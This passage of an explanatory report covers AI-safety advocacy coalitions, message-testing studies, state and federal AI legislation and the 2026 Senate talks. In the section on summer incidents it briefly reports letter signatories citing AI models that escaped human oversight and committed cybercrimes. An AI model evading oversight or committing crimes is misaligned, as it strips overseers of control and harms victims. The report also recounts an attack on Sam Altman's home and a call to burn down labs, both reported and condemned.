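Alternatively, they could keep a separate demand and trade support for it. PauseAI's American branch does something close to this. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any concern about AI, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. An illustrator who has lost work and a programmer who fears extinction can both join for their own reasons.

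Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, thinks the climate movement holds together because its members all want to slow and reverse warming, even though they disagree about almost everything else. Striking screenwriters, people living near data centres and researchers who study superintelligence have no such shared goal. Rogers suggests they might find one if they met regularly. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, expects that people with a poor understanding of AI would overwhelm an alliance of these groups, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Rogers replies that technical people underestimate what the public can understand.

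Some safety advocates worry about "conflationary alliances", in which groups unite around a word that each understands differently, such as "pause" in Leicht's example. These alliances are riskiest for advocates with the most drastic demands. A law requiring companies to publish safety plans can pass with votes from people who have never thought about superintelligence. But a worldwide halt to frontier training might mean limiting who can own advanced chips and negotiating with China, and concern about electricity bills would not persuade anyone to accept that. Legislators would have to understand the danger of superintelligence, and a coalition that avoids the subject will not explain it to them.

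This is a good reason not to merge, but a weaker reason not to trade support, because groups that trade support know they disagree. They can also make their demands precise. "Independent testing of the most capable models, including those a company uses only in-house" is much harder to misread than "AI safety". An ally may still give up a clause, but precise wording makes it obvious when that happens.

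Safety advocates could also offer campaigns against data centres help in exchange for support. Waging Nonviolence reports that these campaigns have plenty of energy but often lack organisers, lawyers and trainers, and that foundations tend to get involved after the important votes. Safety funders could pay for some of this help and ask the campaigns to support model testing in return. They would have to do so openly, because Humans First has faced accusations of astroturfing.

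### Which messages move people to act

In October 2025 the Seismic Foundation and two partners tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the message in each set most likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition, and the one least likely to. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it ranked fourth of the six themes.

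Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Safety advocates could therefore talk about one of the misuses they fear most without leading with extinction. The researchers suspect that international tensions at the time raised the score for the weapons messages.

Forced choices like these rank messages but don't show how many people would take any action. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the threat to them with politics, and often thought it was up to workers themselves to retrain.

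Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action with a randomised trial that tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 British adults. By the end, more than a quarter had signed a real petition for AI regulation. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. These scores are relative, not percentages of people who would act. Anger was more closely associated with action than fear was.

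The two studies' results match on extinction but not on jobs. The studies used different methods in different countries, and they gave people different choices. Seismic had no environmental theme, and Social Change Lab did not test a message about children and AI companions. A campaigner can be fairly confident about which message to avoid in a leaflet, but less confident about which to use.

Both organisations have a stake in the answer. Seismic exists to engage the public on AI. Social Change Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the Climate Emergency Fund as a recent donor, and that fund has given more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. Social Change Lab registered its plan for the trial in advance, which limits how far anyone could skew the result, but a replication by researchers with no ties to campaigning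 would be useful.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction does badly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that these ideas come from other fields and that they have not tested them on AI. They also describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60% across various polls.

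They argue that worry about everyday harms could still lead to laws that guard against catastrophe. If reports of teenagers' suicides after long conversations with chatbots push legislators to act, the resulting law might require testing before release, independent audits, whistleblower protection and clear liability. A regulator could later apply the same powers to more dangerous systems. But the researchers call this outcome "contingent", because legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. They also agree with Leicht that a popular movement built narrowly around catastrophic risk would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive.

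Talking about extinction does not seem to set back allies who work on AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential-threat headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one experiment they also lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points out of ten, a result on the edge of statistical significance, but the drop did not appear in the next, larger experiment.

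Hoes and Gilardi's result supports keeping a distinct safety demand inside an alliance, because a union has little reason to fear that a partner's talk of rogue AI will make its members forget about layoffs. However, the study's participants only rated risks, and a slightly stronger belief that AI could cause a disaster is much less of a commitment than attending a meeting about it.

None of this shows that people who join campaigns about data centres or children come to care more about loss of control, as Sherman hopes. To find out, researchers would have to follow these people and see whether their concern had grown a year later. Until someone does, McCoy's argument is safer, because it only requires allies to make a bargain.

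### ControlAI and the British Parliament

A message that fails with the public may still persuade legislators. ControlAI, with a staff of three, took its case about catastrophic AI risk directly to British parliamentarians, and more than a hundred of them, from several parties, publicly backed AI safety measures. The extinction message may have worked so much better in these meetings than in leaflets because a member of Parliament who agrees to meet can hear the whole argument and ask questions, while leaflets reach people with only a few seconds to spare.

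ControlAI did this without a mass movement or large allies, so its success also supports Leicht's preference for experts who talk to politicians. Rising concern probably helped, since a politician risks less by endorsing a campaign about something that already worries constituents. But a backbencher gives up very little by supporting a campaign publicly, and Britain's promised AI bill has stalled. The government controls most of what Parliament passes, so to get a law, ControlAI's supporters would have to persuade ministers, who also hear from AI companies and have more to lose.

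An alliance could add the pressure ControlAI lacks. ControlAI's contacts in Parliament could help stop ministers from responding to that pressure with the kind of empty law Leicht expects.

### What earlier movements won

Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI's British branch, takes hope from the campaign against the slave trade. Abolitionists lobbied lawmakers while building popular support, and they won against an industry that much of the economy depended on. They formed their committee in 1787, and Parliament banned the trade 20 years later. Full abolition took another three decades. Someone who expects superintelligence soon could use the same methods but would need them to work much faster.

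Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, because anti-nuclear campaigners also warned of a danger that could end civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing both opinion and policy. They think it succeeded because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. People have no such memories of an AI disaster. If this explanation is right, extinction messages may not always perform poorly, and a serious AI accident could make them far more persuasive.

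The environmental movement is the usual example of separate worries growing into a shared cause, with air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually becoming parts of a lasting policy agenda. Trippenbach and colleagues call the comparison with AI a heuristic, not a prediction. De Simone also sees a warning in it, because climate change became a partisan issue in the United States as the movement grew. Liberals' fear of AI has recently risen faster than conservatives', so safety advocates who join a mostly progressive alliance could lose Republican votes they need.

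Britain's Online Safety Act shows that a law can expand well beyond the concern that prompted it. Anger about harm to children helped build support for the act, including anger over the death of Molly Russell, whose father blamed content that Instagram had pushed to her. The act created general duties for platforms and gave new powers to the regulator, Ofcom. Ministers have kept widening those powers and have since extended the act to AI chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues hope for this kind of expansion, but the act covers services that people use, not models that a company keeps in-house.

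Public campaigns may also win longer-lasting gains. In 2021, Meta proposed a huge data centre outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. Residents, farmers and climate activists fought it locally while their allies lobbied the national parliament. They lost the first council vote but won a council majority at the next election. The Senate also blocked the sale of state land that Meta needed. Meta gave up in July 2022, and the government later restricted the largest data centres to two sites.

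Ireland's pause, by contrast, came from the company that runs the electricity grid, which stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin in 2021 because it feared blackouts. Nobody had voted for the pause, and when it lapsed in December 2025 campaigners had no political victory to defend. President Biden's executive order on AI, one of the safety movement's best results from quiet work, was revoked just as easily. The two data-centre disputes suggest why a safety advocate might accept a weaker law if it had a large constituency behind it, though they can't prove a rule about frontier AI.

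### When militants help moderates

The "radical flank effect" is the effect that a movement's more militant groups have on support for its moderate ones. Moderates may look more reasonable by comparison, or the public may blame them for what the militants do. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations made between 1952 and 1970 to seven American civil rights organisations and found that militancy had helped the movement's moderates.

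Cause and effect are hard to separate in historical cases, because activists may turn militant when moderates are already winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) therefore relies on two experiments, with 2,772 participants in all. In the second, some participants read that a climate group, Climate Action Today, held peaceful marches, while others read that its activists damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a moderate group, Global Warming Warning, and rated it.

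| Average rating of the moderate group | After reading about peaceful marches | After reading about violent tactics |
|---|---|---|
| How radical its tactics seemed | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Identification with the group | 53.8 | 59.0 |
| Support for the group | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to attend its event or sign its petition | 48.9 | 53.1 |

The effect on support is real but small. A randomly chosen person who had read about violence would support the moderate group more strongly than a randomly chosen person who had not about 54 times in 100. In the first experiment, on animal rights, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group by 0.24 points and cut support for the militant group by 0.95, about four times as much.

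A group's demands made almost no difference. Calling for an end to all fossil fuel use within a year, instead of phasing out some uses over 15 years, did not significantly change support for the moderates. This is evidence against the idea that PauseAI makes Encode look moderate simply by asking for more. PauseAI's demands are radical, but it doesn't let its members break the law, so its tactics do little to make Encode's look moderate to the public. Legislators may react differently, because they pay closer attention to what groups ask for.

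A real campaign provides some evidence. In 2022, pollsters surveyed the British public just before and just after disruptive protests by the climate group Just Stop Oil. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation, rose from 50.4% to 53.7%, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund pays for activism, and other events that week could have contributed to the rise. Social Change Lab also credits Insulate Britain, whose activists blocked major roads, with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping moderate groups win policy changes, although the public disliked its methods.

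Other researchers have looked for the effect and not found it. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested reactions to activists who blocked public transport and damaged infrastructure, among other tactics. These actions reduced support for the activists and for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and did not help a moderate group. Two smaller studies, in Australia and Britain, found that disruption can turn people against the activists themselves, but found no evidence that it weakened support for the wider movement, according to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025). Because the results are mixed, safety advocates shouldn't count on militants to help them.

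Simpson and colleagues also lend some support to Leicht's worry about shared funders. They warn that the benefit could shrink, or turn into harm, if opponents convince the public that the moderate and militant groups are closely aligned or even the same. Neither of their experiments varied who funded the groups, but in AI safety an opponent could point to shared funding in a single advertisement. A moderate group would be better protected if it had separate funding and had already criticised the militants in public. This would take planning, because a group that waits for a scandal before criticising them will look as if it is only protecting itself.

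### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. They reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about extinction from AI and posted on PauseAI's chat server. This was close to the worst case for safety advocates because the suspect appeared to share their central fear.

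PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack" and all violence, intimidation and harassment. PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had also condemned violence in late 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that a Stop AI activist had allegedly made. The Center for AI Safety had also parted ways with Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips circulated in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

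Many people outside the AI world reacted very differently, and some on Instagram and Reddit joked about the attack or offered to pay the suspect's bail. These reactions are uncomfortable for anyone who hopes to build an alliance on anger, the emotion most closely associated with action in Social Change Lab's trial. Transformer argued that organised politics would give such anger a safer outlet, and pointed out that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might expect if warnings of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. That is plausible, but a larger movement would also have less control over who acts in its name.

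The attack does not seem to have reduced support for regulation. Annenberg happened to run surveys before and after it, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was no lower in the second. Trump's allies still signed the Humans First letter in May.

These tests measure support for AI regulation, not for the groups that advocate it. Someone can want AI regulated and still think less of PauseAI, though most voters probably never connected the suspect with any organisation. Congressional staff know the groups much better, and a national poll can't show whether some staff stopped returning the groups' calls.

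## Have allies backed safety demands when laws were negotiated?

Since 2025, allies have helped safety advocates stop every attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. In September 2026, a dozen of them also asked the Senate for binding rules on frontier AI. But no ally is known to have rejected a bill it otherwise wanted because the bill lacked a frontier safety clause, and none of the fights of 2025 and 2026 forced an ally to make that choice. These fights are good evidence that the coalition can block bills, but much weaker evidence of what its members would give up for one another.

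### The moratorium of 2025

In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Safety groups opposed the moratorium because it would have stopped bills such as SB 53, and their allies opposed it for their own reasons. Demand Progress' *Tech Workers, Teachers, Artists Oppose AI Preemption Measure* describes a letter in which more than 140 organisations warned House leaders about AI making life-or-death decisions over people's health, freedom and employment. 260 state lawmakers also wrote to Congress, and Encode publicised their letter by pointing to children online, elderly victims of scams and hospital patients.

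Republicans had enough senators to pass the bill without Democratic votes. But Woolf reports that three of them, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson, rebelled over the moratorium, and that 17 Republican governors asked Congress to drop it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then nearly saved the moratorium. On 29 June, she agreed with Senator Ted Cruz, a strong backer, to shorten it to five years and exempt state rules on child safety and on the use of creators' likenesses. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act in return. The exemptions did not cover state laws on frontier AI.

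This is the clearest case so far of an ally's champion accepting a deal that left safety advocates out, but the deal lasted only about a day. That night, the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis showing the exemptions might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday, advocacy groups took the analysis to Senate leaders, while Steve Bannon and the conservative activist Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. She withdrew from the deal, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

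Safety groups helped defeat the moratorium with expertise, their oldest source of influence, but they used it to show that the Blackburn-Cruz deal failed children. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, had attacked the deal on the same ground, according to the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. Transformer gives Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the institute a lot of credit, but considers the result more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. It thinks a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks would probably have passed.

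That is a guess, but Blackburn's behaviour supports it, because she gave up the deal only when she learned that it might leave children exposed. The lopsided vote is also a poor measure of how strongly senators felt, because even Cruz endorsed removing the moratorium once he saw he had lost.

When Republicans considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn, the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025) voted by a supermajority to oppose it, citing facial recognition errors, deepfakes and teenage suicides. In a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), supporters of whistleblowers backed a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers but rejected any deal that traded this protection for preemption. They argued that employees would have little to report if Congress wiped out the laws their companies might break.

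Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. The whistleblower groups had been willing to give up something they wanted, but they did so to protect state laws that the whole coalition valued. Turning down whistleblower protection for a frontier clause would have been a much greater favour to safety advocates.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Safety advocates won their first laws in the states, where companies and governors, rather than the advocates' allies, forced them to give up clauses. California's SB 53 also started planning for a public computing cluster, which suited Economic Security California Action, the bill's only sponsor from outside the safety field. That group and the safety advocates could each gain something from the bill without the other giving anything up.

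New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after lawmakers agreed to replace much of the text with wording modelled on SB 53.

| Law | Main clauses kept | Main clauses cut |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Yearly outside audits from 2030 |
| RAISE Act | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm; fines of up to $30 million, reduced to $3 million |

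Both laws lost the clauses that would have burdened companies most, and those that remain require little of a company that does not want to cooperate. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Elon Musk's company xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a minimal plan that describes its precautions in general terms.

But a provision dropped from one state's law can return in another's. In May 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which copied the transparency rules of California and New York and added outside audits. The House vote was unanimous, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had backed all three laws, told Transformer that safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books" (*The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*). Each new state law gives advocates more to lose from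 preemption, so winning their support for a federal deal takes larger concessions.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft federal law on AI. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan, who had wanted closer oversight of AI, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill. The two argued that such a policy would last only if both parties wrote it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

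The frontier rules were the most ambitious part of the draft, which also covered schools, research and labour-market data. They would apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, 2026). These companies would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report serious incidents to CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI. Each violation could cost them $1 million.

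Private auditors would regularly judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. CAISI would license these auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules for them, and revoke the licences of any that broke those rules. It would get $100 million a year and become a regulator, separate from the standards institute it now belongs to.

Bullock thinks this would work much better than the audits in Illinois. Companies there will choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by causing their clients as little trouble as possible. A federal regulator could remove lenient auditors. The Commerce Department could also set a minimum quality for safety plans, which would let it reject a plan as thin as xAI's.

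He also found two serious gaps. The draft didn't make clear what a company would have to do if an auditor found its precautions inadequate. And it protected employees only if they reported a breach of federal law, although much dangerous work on frontier AI may be legal. Trahan's office signalled it might be willing to fix both.

In return for these rules, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development included training a model and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still have regulated what happened after release, and state laws that don't single out AI would still have applied.

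Supporters called this narrow, but Bullock doubts that courts would agree. He points to California's ban on selling meat from mistreated pigs. The Supreme Court struck it down because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. Courts could likewise strike down a state law on what chatbots may tell children if companies can obey it only by training their models differently.

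Bullock says the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps many states' rules on chatbots for children. It would also have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. He is more worried about the stronger laws that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous.

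### How the coalition responded

More than 130 organisations, including unions representing teachers, service workers, communications workers and public employees, asked Congress to reject the draft Great American AI Act. Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* reproduces their letter, in which they called the ban on state laws the main part of the proposal and the rest "wrapping".

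The signatories did consider frontier safety. Their first example of a rule that states might lose was one against helping someone build a bioweapon. They thought the proposal to let CAISI write rules for audits was important and that Congress should consider it separately. But they wanted "far stronger protections than the state laws" in every area that Congress would override. A bill that dealt mainly with frontier AI could not meet this condition if it also overrode state laws on children, discrimination and creators' rights.

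Some allies did not count the frontier rules as a gain. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of big technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft gave up protections for children, civil rights and consumers "for nothing in return". The group's newsletter *Preemption Poison Pills, Big Tech's Failing LGBTQ+ Safety Record* described a shared view that blocking state laws was unacceptable whatever else the bill contained. The presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions issued a joint "hard no".

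Americans for Responsible Innovation, a safety group, started campaigning before the draft was published. In May it launched a petition in Massachusetts with Encode, Public Citizen, Demand Progress and other groups. The petition gathered more than 4,000 signatures. MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* announced ads in Trahan's district that highlighted risks to children and civil rights. The ads began three days before the draft came out.

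Americans for Responsible Innovation then summarised its objections in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026). The summary listed civil rights first, then labour, children, creators and finally frontier risk. On frontier risk, the group made the substantial objection that only developers can see how they train their models, so laws like SB 53 have to regulate development. It also objected that the draft contained no "substantive requirements for model safety". That was a harsh description of a bill that included licensed auditors, but Bullock had also found that companies might be free to ignore the auditors' findings.

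Another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, was less critical of the draft. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the group, praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed its preemption (Roll Call, 2026). The group also signed the letter asking Congress to reject the draft.

### Did safety advocates turn down a good deal?

In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that safety groups rejected real gains to protect their alliance. He complains that the ads ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and that one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thinks the groups bet that they would get better terms as states passed stronger laws and voters came to care more about AI. He also thinks they had committed themselves to allies who would never give up state laws in exchange for a narrow law on frontier safety.

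Leicht calls both bets reasonable and admits that the bill would probably have failed anyway. He worries more about the lesson other politicians will draw. A legislator who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with unions about jobs, or with campaigners about privacy, may conclude that proposing a compromise will bring hostile ads. He fears that safety groups will end up acting like labor unions in disguise.

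Some evidence supports the first bet. In late May, Obernolte was offering only transparency rules in exchange for a moratorium, according to Transformer, which judged that the Illinois law had made that offer untenable. The draft he released about a week later included audits. He and Trahan had been negotiating for months, so the Illinois law may not have caused the change, but advocates who had accepted the earlier offer would have got less.

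The evidence so far gives less support to Leicht's warning about frightened politicians. Three months after the ads, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with two Republican senators. Other legislators may still have stayed away from the issue, and nobody can count the bills they would otherwise have proposed.

Bullock also opposes the draft as written, but he thinks some critics were wrong to reject it without considering it. On 12 June, the Trump administration barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a new model, Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from public use. Bullock sees this as a preview of regulation without legislation, in which officials improvise under laws written for other purposes.

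He suggests overriding only state laws on frontier AI, in exchange for federal rules on the same subject. He believes most safety advocates would support this deal or stay neutral, and that child-safety groups might too, because state child-safety laws would remain. If he is right, the allies objected to losing state protections rather than to a frontier law itself.

Safety advocates therefore do not seem to have rejected a good deal. For three years, the draft would have blocked their best route to stronger laws, and it had little support from either party's leaders. But they had something to bargain with, since Trahan's office was open to changes and her draft offered them more than any earlier federal bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran ads that ignored the safety provisions, which made it harder to argue later for a version with narrower preemption.

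During the fight, safety groups publicly defended laws on children, workers and civil rights, even though this somewhat reduced their chances of winning a federal law on frontier AI. Their own state laws were also at stake, so they were acting partly in their own interest. Their allies had not yet made a comparable sacrifice for them.

### The September letter

In September 2026, senators took up AI safety itself. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had alarmed Congress, and Klobuchar, Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were already drafting a safety bill. Cruz said it would address catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said no other bill had a chance before 2027.

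Frontier companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff feedback on the unpublished draft. OpenAI was the most supportive, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Its support may have worried anyone who wanted strict rules, although OpenAI had also endorsed the audits in Illinois. Safety advocates no longer had to attach a clause to an ally's bill, but they needed allies to help strengthen this bill on catastrophic risk.

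On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they called the risks from the most advanced systems "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential". They wanted the government, instead of companies, to set binding safety standards, independent audits to be mandatory, and states to keep the right to go further than Congress.

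| Type of organisation | Number | Signatories |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 7 | Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer and digital rights | 3 | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge |
| Child safety and young people online | 2 | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us |
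| Democracy and clean government | 2 | Common Cause, Issue One |
| Technology accountability, economic and other progressive groups | 4 | CommonDefense.us, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Tech Oversight Project |
| Conservative family policy | 1 | Institute for Family Studies |
| Hard to classify | 1 | Humans in Control |

At least twelve of the twenty came from outside the safety field. Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was the only politician among the individuals. The others included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the effects of advanced AI.

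The allies supported demands that were unusually close to what safety advocates want. They asked that models be examined before companies deploy them "both internally and externally", which would cover dangerous systems used only in-house. Leicht had doubted that a popular coalition could support such precise demands. The two groups concerned with young people also signed a letter that listed chatbot rules for children among other measures deserving attention, rather than in the minimum they expected from a frontier law.

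The Tech Oversight Project shifted its emphasis when it signed the new letter. In June its director had said that the Trahan–Obernolte draft offered nothing in return for preemption, and in September the organisation was asking for stronger frontier rules. The two positions are compatible because the letter also opposed preemption, so no ally had to give up a state law to sign it.

The signatories of the September letter called their demands the minimum they would expect of a federal framework, but they did not promise to oppose a bill that fell short. The organisations that wrote in June, by contrast, told Congress to reject the Trahan–Obernolte draft. A child-safety group that signed in September could therefore, without breaking any promise to safety advocates, support a law next year that protected children but left out audits of frontier models.

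### What unions asked for

No labour union signed the September letter. Unions had made their own demands in an April 2026 letter to Congress, reproduced in the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, signed it along with unions for teachers, service workers and screenwriters. They praised members of Congress who had introduced bills on workplace surveillance, civil rights and labour-market data. They also wanted federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed. They did not mention catastrophic risk in the letter.

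Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode signed it anyway, and the Future of Life Institute signed later. Safety groups have therefore endorsed labour's demands without getting a union to endorse their own.

| Letter to Congress in 2026 | Main demand | Safety groups that signed | Unions that signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Put workers at the centre of federal AI law | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode, Future of Life Institute | AFL-CIO and several large unions |
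| June | Reject the Great American AI Act | Alliance for Secure AI | Several large unions |
| September | Set binding standards for frontier AI | Seven | None |

The unions may be missing from the letter because its organisers never asked them, or because they didn't have time to approve it while the Senate was moving quickly, so their absence doesn't prove that they refused. The teachers' and actors' unions had been willing to sign the broader Pro-Human declaration. But unions have more members and money than most of the allies that did sign the letter, so safety advocates lacked the support that would probably have impressed senators most.

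The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) likewise focused on union rights in its AI letter that March, although it also wanted a legal framework to ensure that companies develop AI safely. Civil-rights organisations had separate priorities too. In July, The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026) and other groups asked for privacy protections, mandatory bias tests and help for communities that AI disrupts, and they opposed preemption.

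### Did the summer's incidents move the allies?

The allies may have signed in September because events frightened them, regardless of what safety groups had done for them before. The signatories cited a summer "wave of multi-agent AI incidents", whistleblower accounts, and models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. Similarly, IAPP cites reports that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the Senate bill.

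The timing favours this explanation. Seven of the twelve allies that signed the September letter had also signed the June letter, which treated frontier rules as worthwhile but secondary. In September they asked for binding standards and warned of existential risk. There is no public record of safety groups offering them anything new in between. However, the June letter responded to a bill that threatened state laws, so it naturally focused on preemption.

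The incidents probably explain why Public Citizen, Demand Progress and Design It For Us spoke up in September, and earlier cooperation helps explain why they did so in a letter with safety advocates. All three had already worked with Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode on the petition in Massachusetts. The incidents alone do not explain who signed, because unions, civil-rights groups and opponents of data centres could read the same news, but their main organisations did not sign.

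If fear moved the allies, their support could fade before Congress writes a law, or grow after another serious incident. Support based on cooperation should last longer, but safety groups would have to keep helping with their allies' campaigns. The unions' absence suggests that such help does not always bring support.

### After the Senate talks stalled

Lawmakers disagreed about how far the bill should go. Cantwell publicly raised concerns within a day of the first reports (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Senator Bernie Sanders planned a rival bill that would ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted certification of new models and criminal penalties for companies. Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol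 Hill*).

President Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted to require a "kill switch" for AI that companies would control themselves. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that passing anything broader was impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them.

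By 29 September the main talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The reported disagreements were among senators. There is no sign that allies traded away a safety clause or held up the talks to save one.

That same day, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments described by the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*. The accord gave safety advocates part of what they wanted without a law. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by the end of the year (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for their internal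 controls were due by 31 January 2027.

The September signatories had already objected that such promises reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A company can withdraw from a voluntary accord, and the next president can ignore it. But the accord could not override state laws, so safety advocates got a promise of audits without asking their allies to give anything up. The accord may also have made a binding law seem less urgent, particularly to senators who wanted to avoid a fight with the president.

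Guardrails Action, which had signed the June letter against preemption, came closest to making support conditional on safety rules. Gold reported that in October the group warned candidates to commit to safety regulation. This went further than the September letter because politicians who ignored the warning could face consequences. But the group was asking for promises, which are easier to give than votes on a particular bill, and "safety regulation" can mean chatbot rules for children as easily as audits of frontier models.

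By early December, the coalition had stopped preemption and safety advocates had kept their state laws. Congress still had not passed a frontier safety law or enacted any of the federal standards that coalition members had requested. The September demands remained open for the Congress that meets in January 2027.

Transformer reported in May that Democratic leaders had been preparing their own approach since before the election, hoping to regain control of Congress. House Democrats had also set up a commission on AI, and unions and civil-rights groups had already sent it their demands. If Democrats write a bill that protects workers and children but leaves out audits of frontier AI, allies will have to decide whether to hold it up for the safety groups' sake.

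## Did concern about AI affect the 2026 elections?

Concern about AI probably changed few votes for Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Democrats won both chambers, mainly because voters were unhappy about prices and President Trump. But voters chose to restrict data centres almost everywhere they could vote on them directly, and AI super PACs spent $79 million trying to influence who would regulate AI. The elections did not clearly test support for frontier safety, because no ballot measure dealt with it and the safety advocates' best-known candidate lost a primary to someone who also campaigned on AI safety.

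### Where AI ranked among voters' priorities

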